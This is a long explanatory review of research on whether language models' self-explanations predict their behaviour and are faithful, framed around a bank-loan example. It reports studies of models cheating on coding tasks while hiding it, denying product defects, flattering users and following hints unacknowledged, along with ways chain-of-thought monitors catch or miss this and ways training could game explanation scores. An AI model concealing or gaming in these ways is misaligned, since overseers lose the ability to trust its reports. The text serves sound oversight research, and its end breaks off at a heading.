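No tool helped any of the three predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. Results were similar for a second explained model, Qwen3-8B, and for different numbers of tool calls. An automated overnight search for better instructions also produced no gain.

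The small gain here is largely unambiguous, because the predictor did use the tools. It changed its verdict on 8% to 16% of claims when it had them, usually to "this edit will have no effect". With the tool that describes activations, Claude's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools show which ideas are active in the model but not which of them cause the behaviour. They found that the descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims. In one failure, a user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a video-streaming site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions of Gemma's activations mentioned famous streamers, and "xqc" is one, so the predictor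 wrongly answered that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had narrowly favoured the right answer.

The three tools had worked well in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk and an investigator had to discover it. Such a quirk often appears in the activations as an idea that isn't in the prompt. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is usually already in the prompt, so a predictor can read it without any tool.

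Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the test has limits. It is a stand-in for cases where no clean experiment exists, because nobody needs a tool to predict the effect of an edit they could try. The predictors could read activations but not change them, since changing them would have come close to running the experiment. Nobody knows the best attainable score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit. The result also doesn't cover tools that trace a model's internal calculations or examine its parameters.

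In Anthropic's account of the work, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes. Developers often use these tools to study more elaborate behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, and often want to find out what the model believed. A claim that a model believed its action was permitted reassures people mainly because it implies that the model would otherwise have acted differently. The researchers advise treating such causal claims as only suggestive. They also point out that most published case studies don't compare the tool's findings with what a reader could learn from the transcript alone.

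The same caution applies to explanations in words. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's data to train models to explain themselves. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained specific predictions that were often wrong.

### What to compare the gain with

The standard comparison, with and without the explanation, is necessary but leaves too much unexplained. Suppose the bank measures a predictor's accuracy on the same changed applications under four conditions, and also estimates the limit set by the randomness of its model:

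| What the predictor has | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The changed application only | 70 |
| … and the original application and decision | 78 |
| … and a general remark that small changes seldom alter decisions | 82 |
| … and the model's explanation instead of the remark | 85 |
| Limit set by the model's randomness | 95 |

The standard gain is 7 points, from 78% to 85%, which gives an NSG of 32%. But the general remark alone produces 4 of those points, so only 3 clearly depend on the explanation's content. The first row shows how well the predictor does from its own knowledge of lending. If the test hides any names or labels, it also needs an empty explanation that reveals only those.

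If the gain had been zero, the bank would also need to test the predictor with an explanation known to be good. It could write a simple lending rule, generate decisions from it, and see whether the predictor improves after reading the rule. If it doesn't, the predictor can't use even a good explanation, and the zero is no evidence against the model's explanations.

No set of baselines turns the gain into a property of the explanation alone. For explanations E, a predictor P and follow-ups F, it is

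gain(E, P, F) = accuracy of P on F with E − accuracy of P on F without E

The predictor P and the follow-up questions F appear in both terms, but they don't cancel out, because they determine which mistakes the explanation E can correct. A better predictor makes fewer mistakes, and different follow-ups lead to different ones. Even with P and F fixed, a comparison between two explained models isn't entirely fair, since the same changed application may be an easy case for one model and a borderline case for the other.

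The predictor should therefore resemble the people who will read the explanations, and the follow-up questions should resemble the ones they would ask. The bank should report results separately for changes that reverse the decision, because these matter to refused applicants. An auditor may care more about the whole range of applications, so the same explanation could deserve a high score for the auditor and a low one for the applicant.

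## Do models know more about themselves than outsiders do, and can they learn to say it?

Suppose the auditor gets two explanations of the same refusal. The bank's model gives the late payments as the reason, while another lender's model, which also refused the application, gives the low income. Either explanation may help the auditor predict what the bank's model will do with a changed application, since both models have learned a lot about lending. But if the bank's model has privileged access, meaning knowledge of itself that an outsider could not get from its inputs and outputs, its explanation should help more.

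Write E_s for the self-explanation, E_o for the outsider's explanation and, as before, C for everything else the predictor has. The question is then whether

I_V(E_s → Y | C, E_o)

is greater than zero. This is the number of bits that the self-explanation saves for a predictor who has already read the outsider's. Experiments usually measure something easier. They give the predictor one explanation or the other and compare the two gains. In bits, the difference between the gains can't exceed the quantity above, as long as the predictor is able to ignore either explanation, because a predictor with both will then do at least as well as one with E_s alone. A positive difference is therefore evidence that the self-explanation adds something. A difference of zero proves less, because the two explanations may save equally many bits by helping with different cases.

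### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) devised the test that later researchers have adapted. By their definition, a model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data, does not. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" fails this test because any competent model can work it out.

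The researchers asked models to predict properties of their own short answers. A typical question described a prompt, such as a list of countries to continue, and asked for the second character of the model's response. Others asked whether the model would pick the option that made more money, or whether its next number would be even. The model had to answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning. The researchers then gave the model the prompt itself to check the prediction.

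Before fine-tuning, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. After fine-tuning on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. For the main comparison, Binder and colleagues trained Llama 70B to predict itself and trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama's predictions were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's. In another experiment, they changed a model's behaviour with further training that included no questions about itself, and its self-predictions changed along with its behaviour.

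Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may do this by simulating itself, internally working out the answer it would give and then reading off the second character. This is a real advantage over an outsider and would be enough for a prediction test, but it needn't involve any insight into the model's reasons. For example, the model can tell the applicant whether it would approve the loan without the late payments, even if it has no insight into why.

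Models failed to predict properties of their own long outputs, such as stories, and the training didn't improve their performance on related tasks like coordinating with copies of themselves.

### Swapping the explanations

Mayne and colleagues applied the idea to explanations. They replaced each model's explanation of an answer with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the same question. If the answers differed, a predictor might do worse simply because the substitute argued for the wrong one. They used the three strongest models in each family and left out predictors related to the models involved. The table gives NSG with each kind of explanation.

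| Explained models | Own explanations (%) | Other families' explanations (%) | Advantage (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

The advantage is consistent but small. Between 88% and 95% of the gain remains when another model writes the explanation. Since predictors start at about 72% accuracy, three points of NSG mean less than one extra correct guess in a hundred. That is roughly 0.02 bits per follow-up if the predictors' confidence matches their accuracy.

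One case shows why a model's own explanation can help predict its behaviour better than another model's explanation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's stressed low pay, a junior post, age and education. In the follow-up, the employee had more education and had been at the company longer, and the two models disagreed. All five predictors correctly predicted both models' answers when they read each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when they read the other model's. Across the datasets, the advantage of a model's own explanation was largest on the breast cancer records (4.6 points) and smallest on the moral dilemmas (0.9), where explanations helped least in general.

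### What else could produce the advantage?

A model that reasons before answering can reread its reasoning when it explains the answer, but an outsider can't. The model's advantage might therefore come from seeing that reasoning and not from any knowledge of its own workings. The Gemma models, which write no reasoning before answering, had the smallest advantage. When Mayne and colleagues included every model in each family, instead of the top three, Gemma's advantage fell to 0.8 points, with an interval that only just excludes zero. But two larger models kept an advantage when their reasoning was switched off. When these two swapped explanations, Claude Sonnet 4.5's advantage was 3.4 points without reasoning and 4.9 to 6.5 with it. GPT-5.2's was 8.9 points without reasoning, though with a wide margin of error, and 4.7 to 6.6 with it.

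Even these results don't quite isolate introspection. Mayne and colleagues randomized whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first. When the explanation came first, the model may have followed that reasoning to its answer. Comparing the two orders would show how much of Gemma's advantage remains when the answer comes first.

Shared style is a less likely cause, because no predictor came from the same family as the explainer. But this precaution means that the two kinds of explanation were tested with slightly different sets of predictors, whose accuracies differ by up to seven points. Based on the predictors' average accuracies and the published formulas, the mismatch could favour Qwen's own explanations by about one percentage point, which is as large as Qwen's whole advantage. It would slightly disadvantage Gemini's, which still came out ahead. So the overall finding probably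 holds, but the figure for any one family is uncertain.

The largest gap between the result and its interpretation arises because the substitute explanations came from models that were explaining their own answers. None of them had studied the other model's behaviour or tried to explain it. Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that can't be derived from a model's inputs and outputs. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, that different models reach the same answer for somewhat different reasons and that their explanations reflect some of the difference. An outsider who had seen a thousand of GPT-5.2's predictions might also have noticed that they depended on length of service.

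### Outsiders who have done their homework

Training the outsider on the model's behaviour, as Binder and colleagues did, is a stricter test. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, applied it to a model's internal workings. They trained models to describe which inputs activate an internal feature, to predict what happens when an experimenter replaces some of the activations, and to predict how an answer changes when a hint disappears from the question. (The model being explained stayed fixed, so the "self" that did the explaining was strictly a retrained copy.)

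Llama 8B explained its own internal features better than most outsiders did, including a version of Llama with nine times as many parameters. It also learned faster, reaching 71% of its final score with 0.8% of the training data. With the same share of the data, Qwen3-8B, learning to explain Llama, reached 35% of its own final score, which was lower. The outsiders did worse partly because the explainer received each feature as a string of numbers, which Llama 8B could use directly and the larger Llama could not. When Li and colleagues first trained a layer to convert one model's numbers into the other's, the larger Llama caught up on one measure for features of the kind used in training. For whole activations it remained well behind, scoring 34 against 50.

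The hint experiment is closest to a prediction test. Each model had to predict whether removing the hint would change an answer and, if so, to what. Qwen3-8B was exactly right 62.7% of the time about itself and 33.1% about Llama. Llama was right 18.2% of the time about itself and 14.6% about Qwen. Li and colleagues count this as privileged access because each model predicted itself better than it predicted the other. The original test compares how well different models predict the same model. Llama fails that test because Qwen predicted Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did (33.1% against 18.2%). Training hadn't helped Llama on this measure, as the untrained version scored 21.0%.

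Karvonen and colleagues found no privileged access in the same two models. They used CHIVE's experiments with edited prompts to train each model to predict whether an edit would change a model's behaviour. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and vice versa. The training also improved predictions about hints, which it had not covered, and brought an 8-billion-parameter model to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. But the models seem to have learned what models like them generally do, which an outsider can learn from the same examples.

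Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain the causes of their behaviour in open-ended reports, which are much closer to what users want. This worked less well. Only the larger of their two models, with 397 billion parameters, improved noticeably, and only on hints. As described earlier, the resulting explanations misled strong predictors.

Self-simulation might account for part of the disagreement. A model can feasibly work out a one-word answer internally, but CHIVE's questions concern how often something happens across many long responses, and no model can simulate all of those internally. This fits the failure of Binder and colleagues' models on stories. However, Karvonen and colleagues point out that the same researchers also found no self-advantage for hints, where the answer is a single letter, and this explanation doesn't fit that result.

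The newest evidence favours privileged access, though less strongly than its headline scores imply. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer has the same parameters as the assistant that talks to users and processes the same conversation, but it is rewarded in training only for accurate statements about the assistant. In tests on whether the assistant had flattered a user, lied under pressure or cheated on a coding task, the observer scored 0.907, where guessing scores 0.5. Two larger outside models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647.

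Yet an outside model that read the transcripts without any of this training scored 0.828. It had no more access than the two trained outsiders, so lack of access can't be the only reason they did so badly. The 0.08 gap between the observer and the untrained reader is probably a better measure of how much sharing parameters helps here, though some of that gap may come from the observer's training.

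### Explanations that keep up with the model

The examples used to train a model to explain itself describe the model as it was before training. The training changes the model, so it may learn to describe its earlier version instead of its current one.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this need not happen. They recorded how Qwen3-8B's answers changed when they removed a hint, and trained the model to report those changes. A second term in the training objective penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour. It still drifted a little, so some recorded answers were out of date. On those questions, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour rather than the record it had learned from 79% of the time. The figure was 82% when the model had to say whether its moral judgement of a story depended on whose point of view the story took,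 and 63% for whether a user's stated role affected its refusals.

Without the penalty for drifting, the effect reversed, and the explanations matched the old model better. Guo and colleagues think the training examples have to remain mostly true of the model while it learns. When they rewrote the examples at every step so that a chosen fraction was correct, the explanations tracked current behaviour at about 70% correct and collapsed at 60%. That threshold can't fully explain the results, because explanations also tracked Qwen's behaviour when all the examples described Llama, although the two models' correct explanations agreed only 53% of the time. Perhaps Llama's differences from Qwen interfere less with learning than random errors do. Even so, with Llama's examples, matches to Qwen's own behaviour fell from 88% to 69%.

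The effect plausibly occurs because the rule "work out what I would answer without the hint" is simpler than memorising thousands of reports, and still fits most of them when some are wrong. Guo and colleagues found support for this by copying activations from one question into another and measuring how much the copying changed the answer and the explanation. The two changes had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. So the model trained with the penalty seems to use much of the same computation to answer and to describe its answers.

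In practice, developers may not have to collect new explanations each time a model changes. Guo and colleagues mixed the explanation training with other training, including friendly dialogue that makes models more inclined to agree with users, and the explanations changed to match the new behaviour. But each model learned only one kind of report about one kind of cue, and a report such as "My answer would change to B" predicts behaviour without giving a reason for it.

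### Rewarding explanations that help a predictor

The methods so far train a model to imitate correct statements about itself. Mayne and colleagues suggest that NSG could be a training incentive, so that a model would learn to write whatever helps a predictor. Hase and Potts (2026) trained models on a closely related score in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*.

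Their method starts with a pair of questions. In the simpler version, the original question contains a planted cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers, and the follow-up is the same question without it. The explained model reasons and answers both. A predictor then reads the original question, the reasoning and the answer, and guesses the answer to the follow-up. If the guess is right, the reasoning counts as a good example. If it is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to make the predictor guess correctly. The model then trains on both kinds of example, and the whole process repeats for up to six rounds. Apart from a small constant, the quantity to be minimised is

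−R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x))

where r⁺ and y⁺ are the good reasoning and its answer, r⁻ and y⁻ are the bad ones, and x is the question. The first term makes good reasoning more probable and the second makes bad reasoning less so. The weight R depends on whether the reasoning actually changed the predictor's guess for better or worse, which a second guess, made without the reasoning, reveals.

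Training made the influence of cues much easier to detect. Before training, the predictor detected 12% of the cases in which a cue changed the answer to a question about whether one sentence follows from another. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and adds that she thinks not. Before training, the model called it a minor matter and agreed with her. Afterwards, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would have answered yes, but "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". Describing the test in a model's instructions also helped, but much less.

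Hase and Potts also used follow-up questions written by a language model, such as the same question about a different substance. On these, the predictor's accuracy rose by only about two points, and just part of that gain came from the reasoning. On two of the four main datasets, the benefit of reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and 3.0 on the other. On the remaining two, a predictor without access to the reasoning also improved, because the model's answers had become easier to predict.

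The success with cues is also narrow. The rewritten examples admit to following a cue, so the model may have learned one type of confession, and the low rate of false alarms shows that it learned when to make it. But after similar training on cues against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect, the combined score for detection and false alarms rose only from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts found no transfer between planted cues and invented follow-ups.

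### Revelation and replacement

The two datasets where the answers changed point to a general hazard. Any score for predictive explanations depends on both the explanation and the behaviour, so training can raise it by changing either. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, call the two routes revelation and replacement. In revelation, the model behaves as before but its reasoning now exposes what it is doing, while in replacement both its reasoning and its behaviour change.

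Suppose the bank's model relies on postcodes, but its explanations cite late payments. Training it for a better score might lead it to mention postcodes, or to stop using them and base its decisions on late payments instead. The auditor's predictions improve in both cases.

Anwar and colleagues train models to increase the mutual information between the reasoning and the output for a given prompt, with particular attention to the least informative reasoning. This score doesn't favour honesty, since reasoning that always describes the opposite of what the model does is as informative as accurate reasoning. It also doesn't reward every honest model. If a model always cheats on programming tasks and its reasoning always discloses this, the reasoning carries no information about whether it cheats, because that was already certain.

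To discourage private codes, Anwar and colleagues limit how much training can change the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning. The model can still change which reasoning it writes, so both routes remain open. Which one it takes depends largely on what it could already do. For example, a model that never solves programming tasks properly can't easily start doing so.

They tried the method on a small model that had learned to cheat while concealing it. After training, the share of programming tasks on which it cheated fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the share for which it wrote correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. This was mostly replacement, since the old model also tended to write correct programs when given the new reasoning. The remaining cheating showed signs of revelation. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught 37.4% of it, up from 1.4% before training, while false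 alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. However, these are different cases from the ones before training, and training may have removed the best-hidden cheating first.

The same mixture appeared in a customer-support model that had learned to deny known product defects. Its denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of relevant cases, and the share of denials that the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

Replacing the old behaviour was welcome in both examples because it was bad and the researchers checked, by a separate standard, that the new behaviour was better. The bank could be equally content if its model stopped using postcodes and still made sound decisions. The new explanations would be more accurate about the new model, which is the one applicants will face.

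Making behaviour easier to explain is harmful if it makes the behaviour worse. On difficult science questions, removing the limit on changes reduced a model's accuracy from 46.6% to 27.4% and made its reasoning harder to follow. A bank's model might start refusing everyone with a late payment because its earlier, finer judgements were hard to put into words. If the reward is the predictor's raw accuracy, giving everybody the same decision would score even higher. Rewarding the gain from the explanation removes that incentive but creates another, because there is more to gain when behaviour is hard to predict without the explanation. A model could state an arbitrary rule with each decision, follow it on the follow-ups, and earn up to a full bit for each one.

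Replacement also doesn't help if the aim was to find out about the old model. Training that stops the model using postcodes also removes the evidence that it used them, and the applicants whom the old model refused will get explanations from a model that would have treated them differently. The new behaviour may also extend only to inputs like those in the training. The model would then match its explanations in the auditor's tests but still use postcodes elsewhere.

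A developer can tell the two routes apart by keeping a copy of the model from before training. Suppose predictors are right 80% of the time with the old explanations and 90% with the new ones. The developer can then test whether the new explanations also help predict the old model's decisions, using cases where both models gave the same original answer. If accuracy rises to 90% there too, the new explanations reveal something that was already true of the old model. If it stays at 80%, the behaviour has changed. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* includes a check of this kind. Its main scores come from transcripts that the assistant produced before the observer's training began, so the observer couldn't have gained its 0.907 by making the assistant easier to describe.

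## Is an explanation that predicts behaviour also faithful?

Suppose the bank has taken every precaution described so far, and its model's explanations raise a good predictor's accuracy from 70% to 90% on realistic follow-ups. An applicant the model refused could still ask whether the late payments were really the reason, and this result doesn't obviously answer that question.

### What faithfulness requires

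A faithful explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, but researchers have no agreed way to compare a network's calculation with an explanation in words. Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed existing tests of faithfulness and found no shared definition of the term, only three assumptions that the tests relied on.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If that is true, an explanation that implies decisions the model doesn't make must be unfaithful. The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if it reasons about them similarly. The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently. The linearity assumption fails for the model described earlier, which approves applicants who have either a guarantor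 or an account with the bank but not both, because a guarantor helps applicants without an account and harms those with one.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe these assumptions without endorsing them. They connect prediction tests with the model assumption, because a reader's guesses turn a verbal explanation into decisions that can be compared with the model's.

Mayne and colleagues argue for such tests on the grounds that a faithful explanation should reveal the criteria behind a decision, and someone who knows the criteria should be able to apply them to a similar case. In their example, a model changes its answer about heart disease when only the patient's age changes. Age must have mattered, so a faithful explanation of the first answer should have mentioned it, and a predictor who had read that explanation would have been better able to predict the change.

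This is an argument that faithful explanations help predict behaviour. A prediction test relies on the converse, that explanations which help predict behaviour are faithful. There are counterexamples to both claims.

### False explanations that predict well

Suppose two lenders use small programs that refuse any loan larger than 40% of the applicant's income. One program divides the loan by the income and compares the result with 0.4. The other multiplies the income by 0.4 and compares the result with the loan. For a $20,000 loan and an income of $41,000, the first gets 0.49 and the second gets $16,400, and both refuse. "I divided the loan by the income and got more than 0.4" is true of one program and false of the other, yet it predicts both perfectly. (An applicant with no income would expose the difference, because dividing by zero fails. If the first program handles that case separately,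 even this difference disappears.)

So the model assumption is false for ordinary computer programs. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the values inside the model at each stage. When the outputs are always the same, the difference doesn't matter to an applicant, but it may matter to a developer who plans to modify the program, since the same modification can affect the two versions differently.

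A more worrying case is an explanation that cites something merely correlated with the real cause. Suppose the bank's model decides by postcode, its explanations cite income, and the two imply the same decision in 90% of follow-ups. Suppose also that a predictor who knew the true criterion would be right 90% of the time. A predictor who believed the false explanation would then be right 82% of the time, only eight percentage points lower.

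The problem shows up on follow-ups that raise the income but keep the postcode the same. The predictor is right on 90% of these if income is the real criterion, but on only 10% if the real criterion is postcode. Each right guess on these follow-ups therefore multiplies the odds that income is the real criterion by nine. A right guess on an ordinary follow-up multiplies them by only 1.1, so it would take more than twenty in a row to provide as much evidence.

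Pairs of real records tend to preserve correlations such as the one between income and postcode, because people with higher incomes often live in different places from people with lower incomes. Mayne and colleagues reduce this problem by allowing at most two features to change within a pair, which keeps most of the others fixed. But if income and postcode are the two that change, the pair can't be used to separate their effects.

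*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that didn't. The income explanation is both. The paper reproduces a real case in which GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. The model preferred the woman in 74% of runs, and one explanation said that only she had problem-solving skills. When the experimenters swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, the model preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of runs, and one explanation cited her experience. None of the explanations gave gender as a reason. A predictor who believed the problem-solving explanation would have expected the 26-year-old to win again.

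An explanation can also help prediction through something other than its meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly responsible for each decision, but in fact highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People trust the more sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

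The model that always does the opposite of what its explanations imply is an extreme case. Its explanations are all false, but each one gives a full bit of information to a predictor that has learned to reverse them. The choice of predictor therefore affects what the score measures. A trained predictor better measures how much information the explanations carry, but a predictor without such training gives better evidence about whether their plain meaning is true.

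### True explanations that predict badly

Suppose a model refuses an application from someone who has been bankrupt three times. Nearly any predictor will predict that the model would refuse variants of the application too, so the explanation "I refused because of the bankruptcies" may be true and still not improve the predictor's accuracy. The same explanation might help a less experienced predictor considerably.

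A predictor may also be unable to use a true explanation. In the earlier hummingbird and pea example, the model did compare weights, but the predictor didn't know what the model thought a dollar bill weighed. The explanation "I refused because your risk score was 0.71" has the same problem if nobody can work out the score for the changed application.

A true explanation can make prediction worse. Suppose a bank's program checks for late payments, refuses at once if it finds any, and otherwise checks income. It refuses an applicant who would fail both checks, and explains that it refused because of the late payments. This explanation is true because the program never checked the applicant's income. But if the bank removes the late payments, the program checks income and refuses again. A predictor who raised their estimate of the chance of approval from 50% to 90% after reading the explanation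 loses 3.3 bits instead of one.

This program violates the prediction assumption because it makes the same decision on two similar applications for different reasons. If a tester changes one fact at a time, Luo and colleagues' definition of soundness also classifies an accurate report of what the program did as unsound. Removing the late payments alone leaves the decision unchanged, so they appear to have had no effect.

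### Planting the reason

Other tests of faithfulness don't need a predictor. A hint test adds a cue to a question and checks whether the model follows the cue and mentions it in its explanation. In one question, Luo and colleagues ask whether the sentence "Zack Greinke struck out" is plausible, then add that the user likes the option "implausible". If the model switches to that option, the cue very probably caused the switch, and a complete explanation should mention it. The usual score is the share of explanations for switched answers that mention the cue, corrected for answers that switched by chance.

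The experimenter thus knows one true cause of the behaviour, which an ordinary prediction test never provides. But the other causes remain unknown, and an explanation could correctly include the hint's influence while being wrong about everything else.

Mayne and colleagues object that hint tests have a "vanishing signal", because the tests depend on models falling for hints and more capable models do so less often. They cite Anthropic's statement in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 documentation that the company had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". A prediction test doesn't have this problem, because even a very capable model should change its answer when relevant facts change.

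*Lie to Me* (2026) examined more than 10,000 answers that written hints had influenced and found that reasoning models still acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. They did so least often for two kinds of hint that applied social pressure (35.5% and 53.9%) and most often for two that involved breaking rules (77.7% and 79.4%). *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) found that all eleven models it tested sometimes followed simple hints without saying so, at rates that differed about tenfold. When the hints were complex, the models seldom concealed what they were doing, and Qwen3.5-122B was the one clear exception.

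Even if the signal does fade, a rare failure can be serious, and hint tests are designed to find failures that an average would hide. Luo and colleagues' results illustrate this. They calculated NSG on 100 questions for Qwen3.5-9B and 86 for Gemma-4-12B, all of which were questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. They also calculated a "causal concept" score, the correlation between how much each part of a question affects the answer and how often explanations cite it as an influence. The table compares the untreated models with two attempts to improve them. One is to instruct the model to ignore the user's opinion. The other is to delete whatever the first explanation didn't cite and ask the question again.

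| Score | Model | Untreated | Told to ignore opinions | Uncredited parts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of explanations that mention the hint | Qwen | 0.225 | 0.019 | 1 |
| | Gemma | 0.120 | 0.000 | 1 |
| Causal concept score | Qwen | 0.274 | 0.475 | 0.873 |
| | Gemma | 0.335 | 0.574 | 0.924 |
| NSG | Qwen | −0.083 | −0.025 | 0.211 |
| | Gemma | −0.190 | 0.083 | 0.125 |

(Luo and colleagues calculated the share that mention the hint from a larger set of 2,000 questions.)

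The untreated models' explanations made prediction worse on these questions. The effect was clear for Gemma, but for Qwen the margin of error includes zero. So a prediction test can detect unacknowledged hints if it focuses on questions like these. The hints would hardly affect the result of a general test. If 5% of the questions behaved like Gemma's and the rest had an NSG of 35%, the overall NSG would still be about 32%, assuming the same baseline accuracy throughout.

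The instruction to ignore opinions raised the causal concept score and NSG, although the margins of error on NSG are wide. But when the models still followed a hint, their explanations almost never mentioned it. A developer with only NSG might conclude that the instruction had made the explanations more faithful, and one with only the hint test might conclude the opposite. Both would be partly right, because the hints probably influenced fewer answers, but the explanations disclosed the remaining influence less often.

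Deleting the parts of the question that the explanation doesn't credit brings the first score to 1 by construction, because any hint the explanation doesn't mention is gone. This changes the answer to fit the explanation and doesn't reveal what produced the original answer. That is reasonable in a question about a nursing job, where gender shouldn't count anyway. The method also depends on a second model to identify what the explanation credits, and on the new explanation crediting the same things as the old one.

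### Editing the reasoning, or comparing what mattered

When a model reasons before it answers, an experimenter can cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or replace it with dots, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, it apparently didn't depend on the reasoning, and the test counts the reasoning as unfaithful. Rephrasing the reasoning, by contrast, should leave the answer unchanged.

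These edits test whether the model used the text, not whether the text is accurate. A model that can work out the answer without writing anything down may write an accurate account of its method and then not use it. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared tests of this kind with human judgements and found that the tests fail on questions the model gets wrong, where an accurate explanation would often be most useful. But by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, people can't reliably judge faithfulness either, so some of the errors may be in the human judgements.

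Other tests edit the input. If a model says certain words were important and that explanation is faithful, the model should no longer be able to reach the same answer without them. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used this and similar checks, and found that the results depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. On judging whether a text was positive or negative, for example, Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon 40B each did best with a different kind of explanation.

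CC-SHAP estimates how much each word of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and counts the explanation as faithful if the two patterns agree. Agreement doesn't establish that the explanation is true, because the words "two late payments" could strongly influence both a refusal and the sentence "the late payments made no difference". The causal concept score would detect that false denial, because it depends on which factors the explanation credits. But it doesn't check direction, so an explanation that the late payments had counted in the applicant's favour would still be treated as crediting them.

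### Testing the tests

To find out which of these methods can recognise a faithful explanation, researchers need models whose reasons they know. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, made pairs of such models by changing what a model had learned. One version might learn that Berlin is the capital of France, and another that London is. Both should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first version but not to the second.

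A method's causal diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score:

D = P(score of faithful explanation > score of unfaithful explanation)

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven methods with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, on four kinds of question: facts, analogies, counting and multi-step reasoning. In the main experiment, they changed the models' beliefs through the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves to make sure each matched its version. The table gives each method's lowest and highest score over the eight combinations of model and question type. For a method that gives finely graded scores, guessing yields about 0.5.

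| Method | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 0.266 | 0.824 |
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.286 | 0.752 |
| Insert a mistake | 0.405 | 0.599 |
| Rephrase the reasoning | 0.509 | 0.609 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation before the answer | 0.318 | 0.939 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.345 | 0.898 |
| Predict the original answer | 0.005 | 0.077 |
| Insert a random word into the question | 0.000 | 0.000 |

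Rephrasing was the most reliable method, but it was significantly better than guessing in only five of the eight combinations, and never by much. CC-SHAP's highest and lowest scores both came from the analogies, where the "known" reasons are doubtful. The edited models should have assigned a higher probability to the matching explanation than to the other one, but on the analogies they did so less than half the time. On the other questions, CC-SHAP scored between 0.47 and 0.60.

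Prediction scores very poorly here, but this is little evidence about prediction with follow-ups. In this version of the test, a predictor has to give the original answer, and both explanations support the same one. The predictor therefore usually does equally well with either, and a tie counts as a failure. Ties lower the scores of every all-or-nothing method in the same way. For instance, replacing the reasoning with dots scored 0.824 on Qwen's factual questions with graded scores, but 0.008 when the only verdicts were faithful and unfaithful.

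A follow-up such as "Is Berlin the capital of France?" should easily separate the two versions, because one should answer yes and the other no. Only the faithful explanation leads a predictor to the right guess. No follow-up could separate the two lending programs, because they never differ in behaviour.

### One applicant in a hundred

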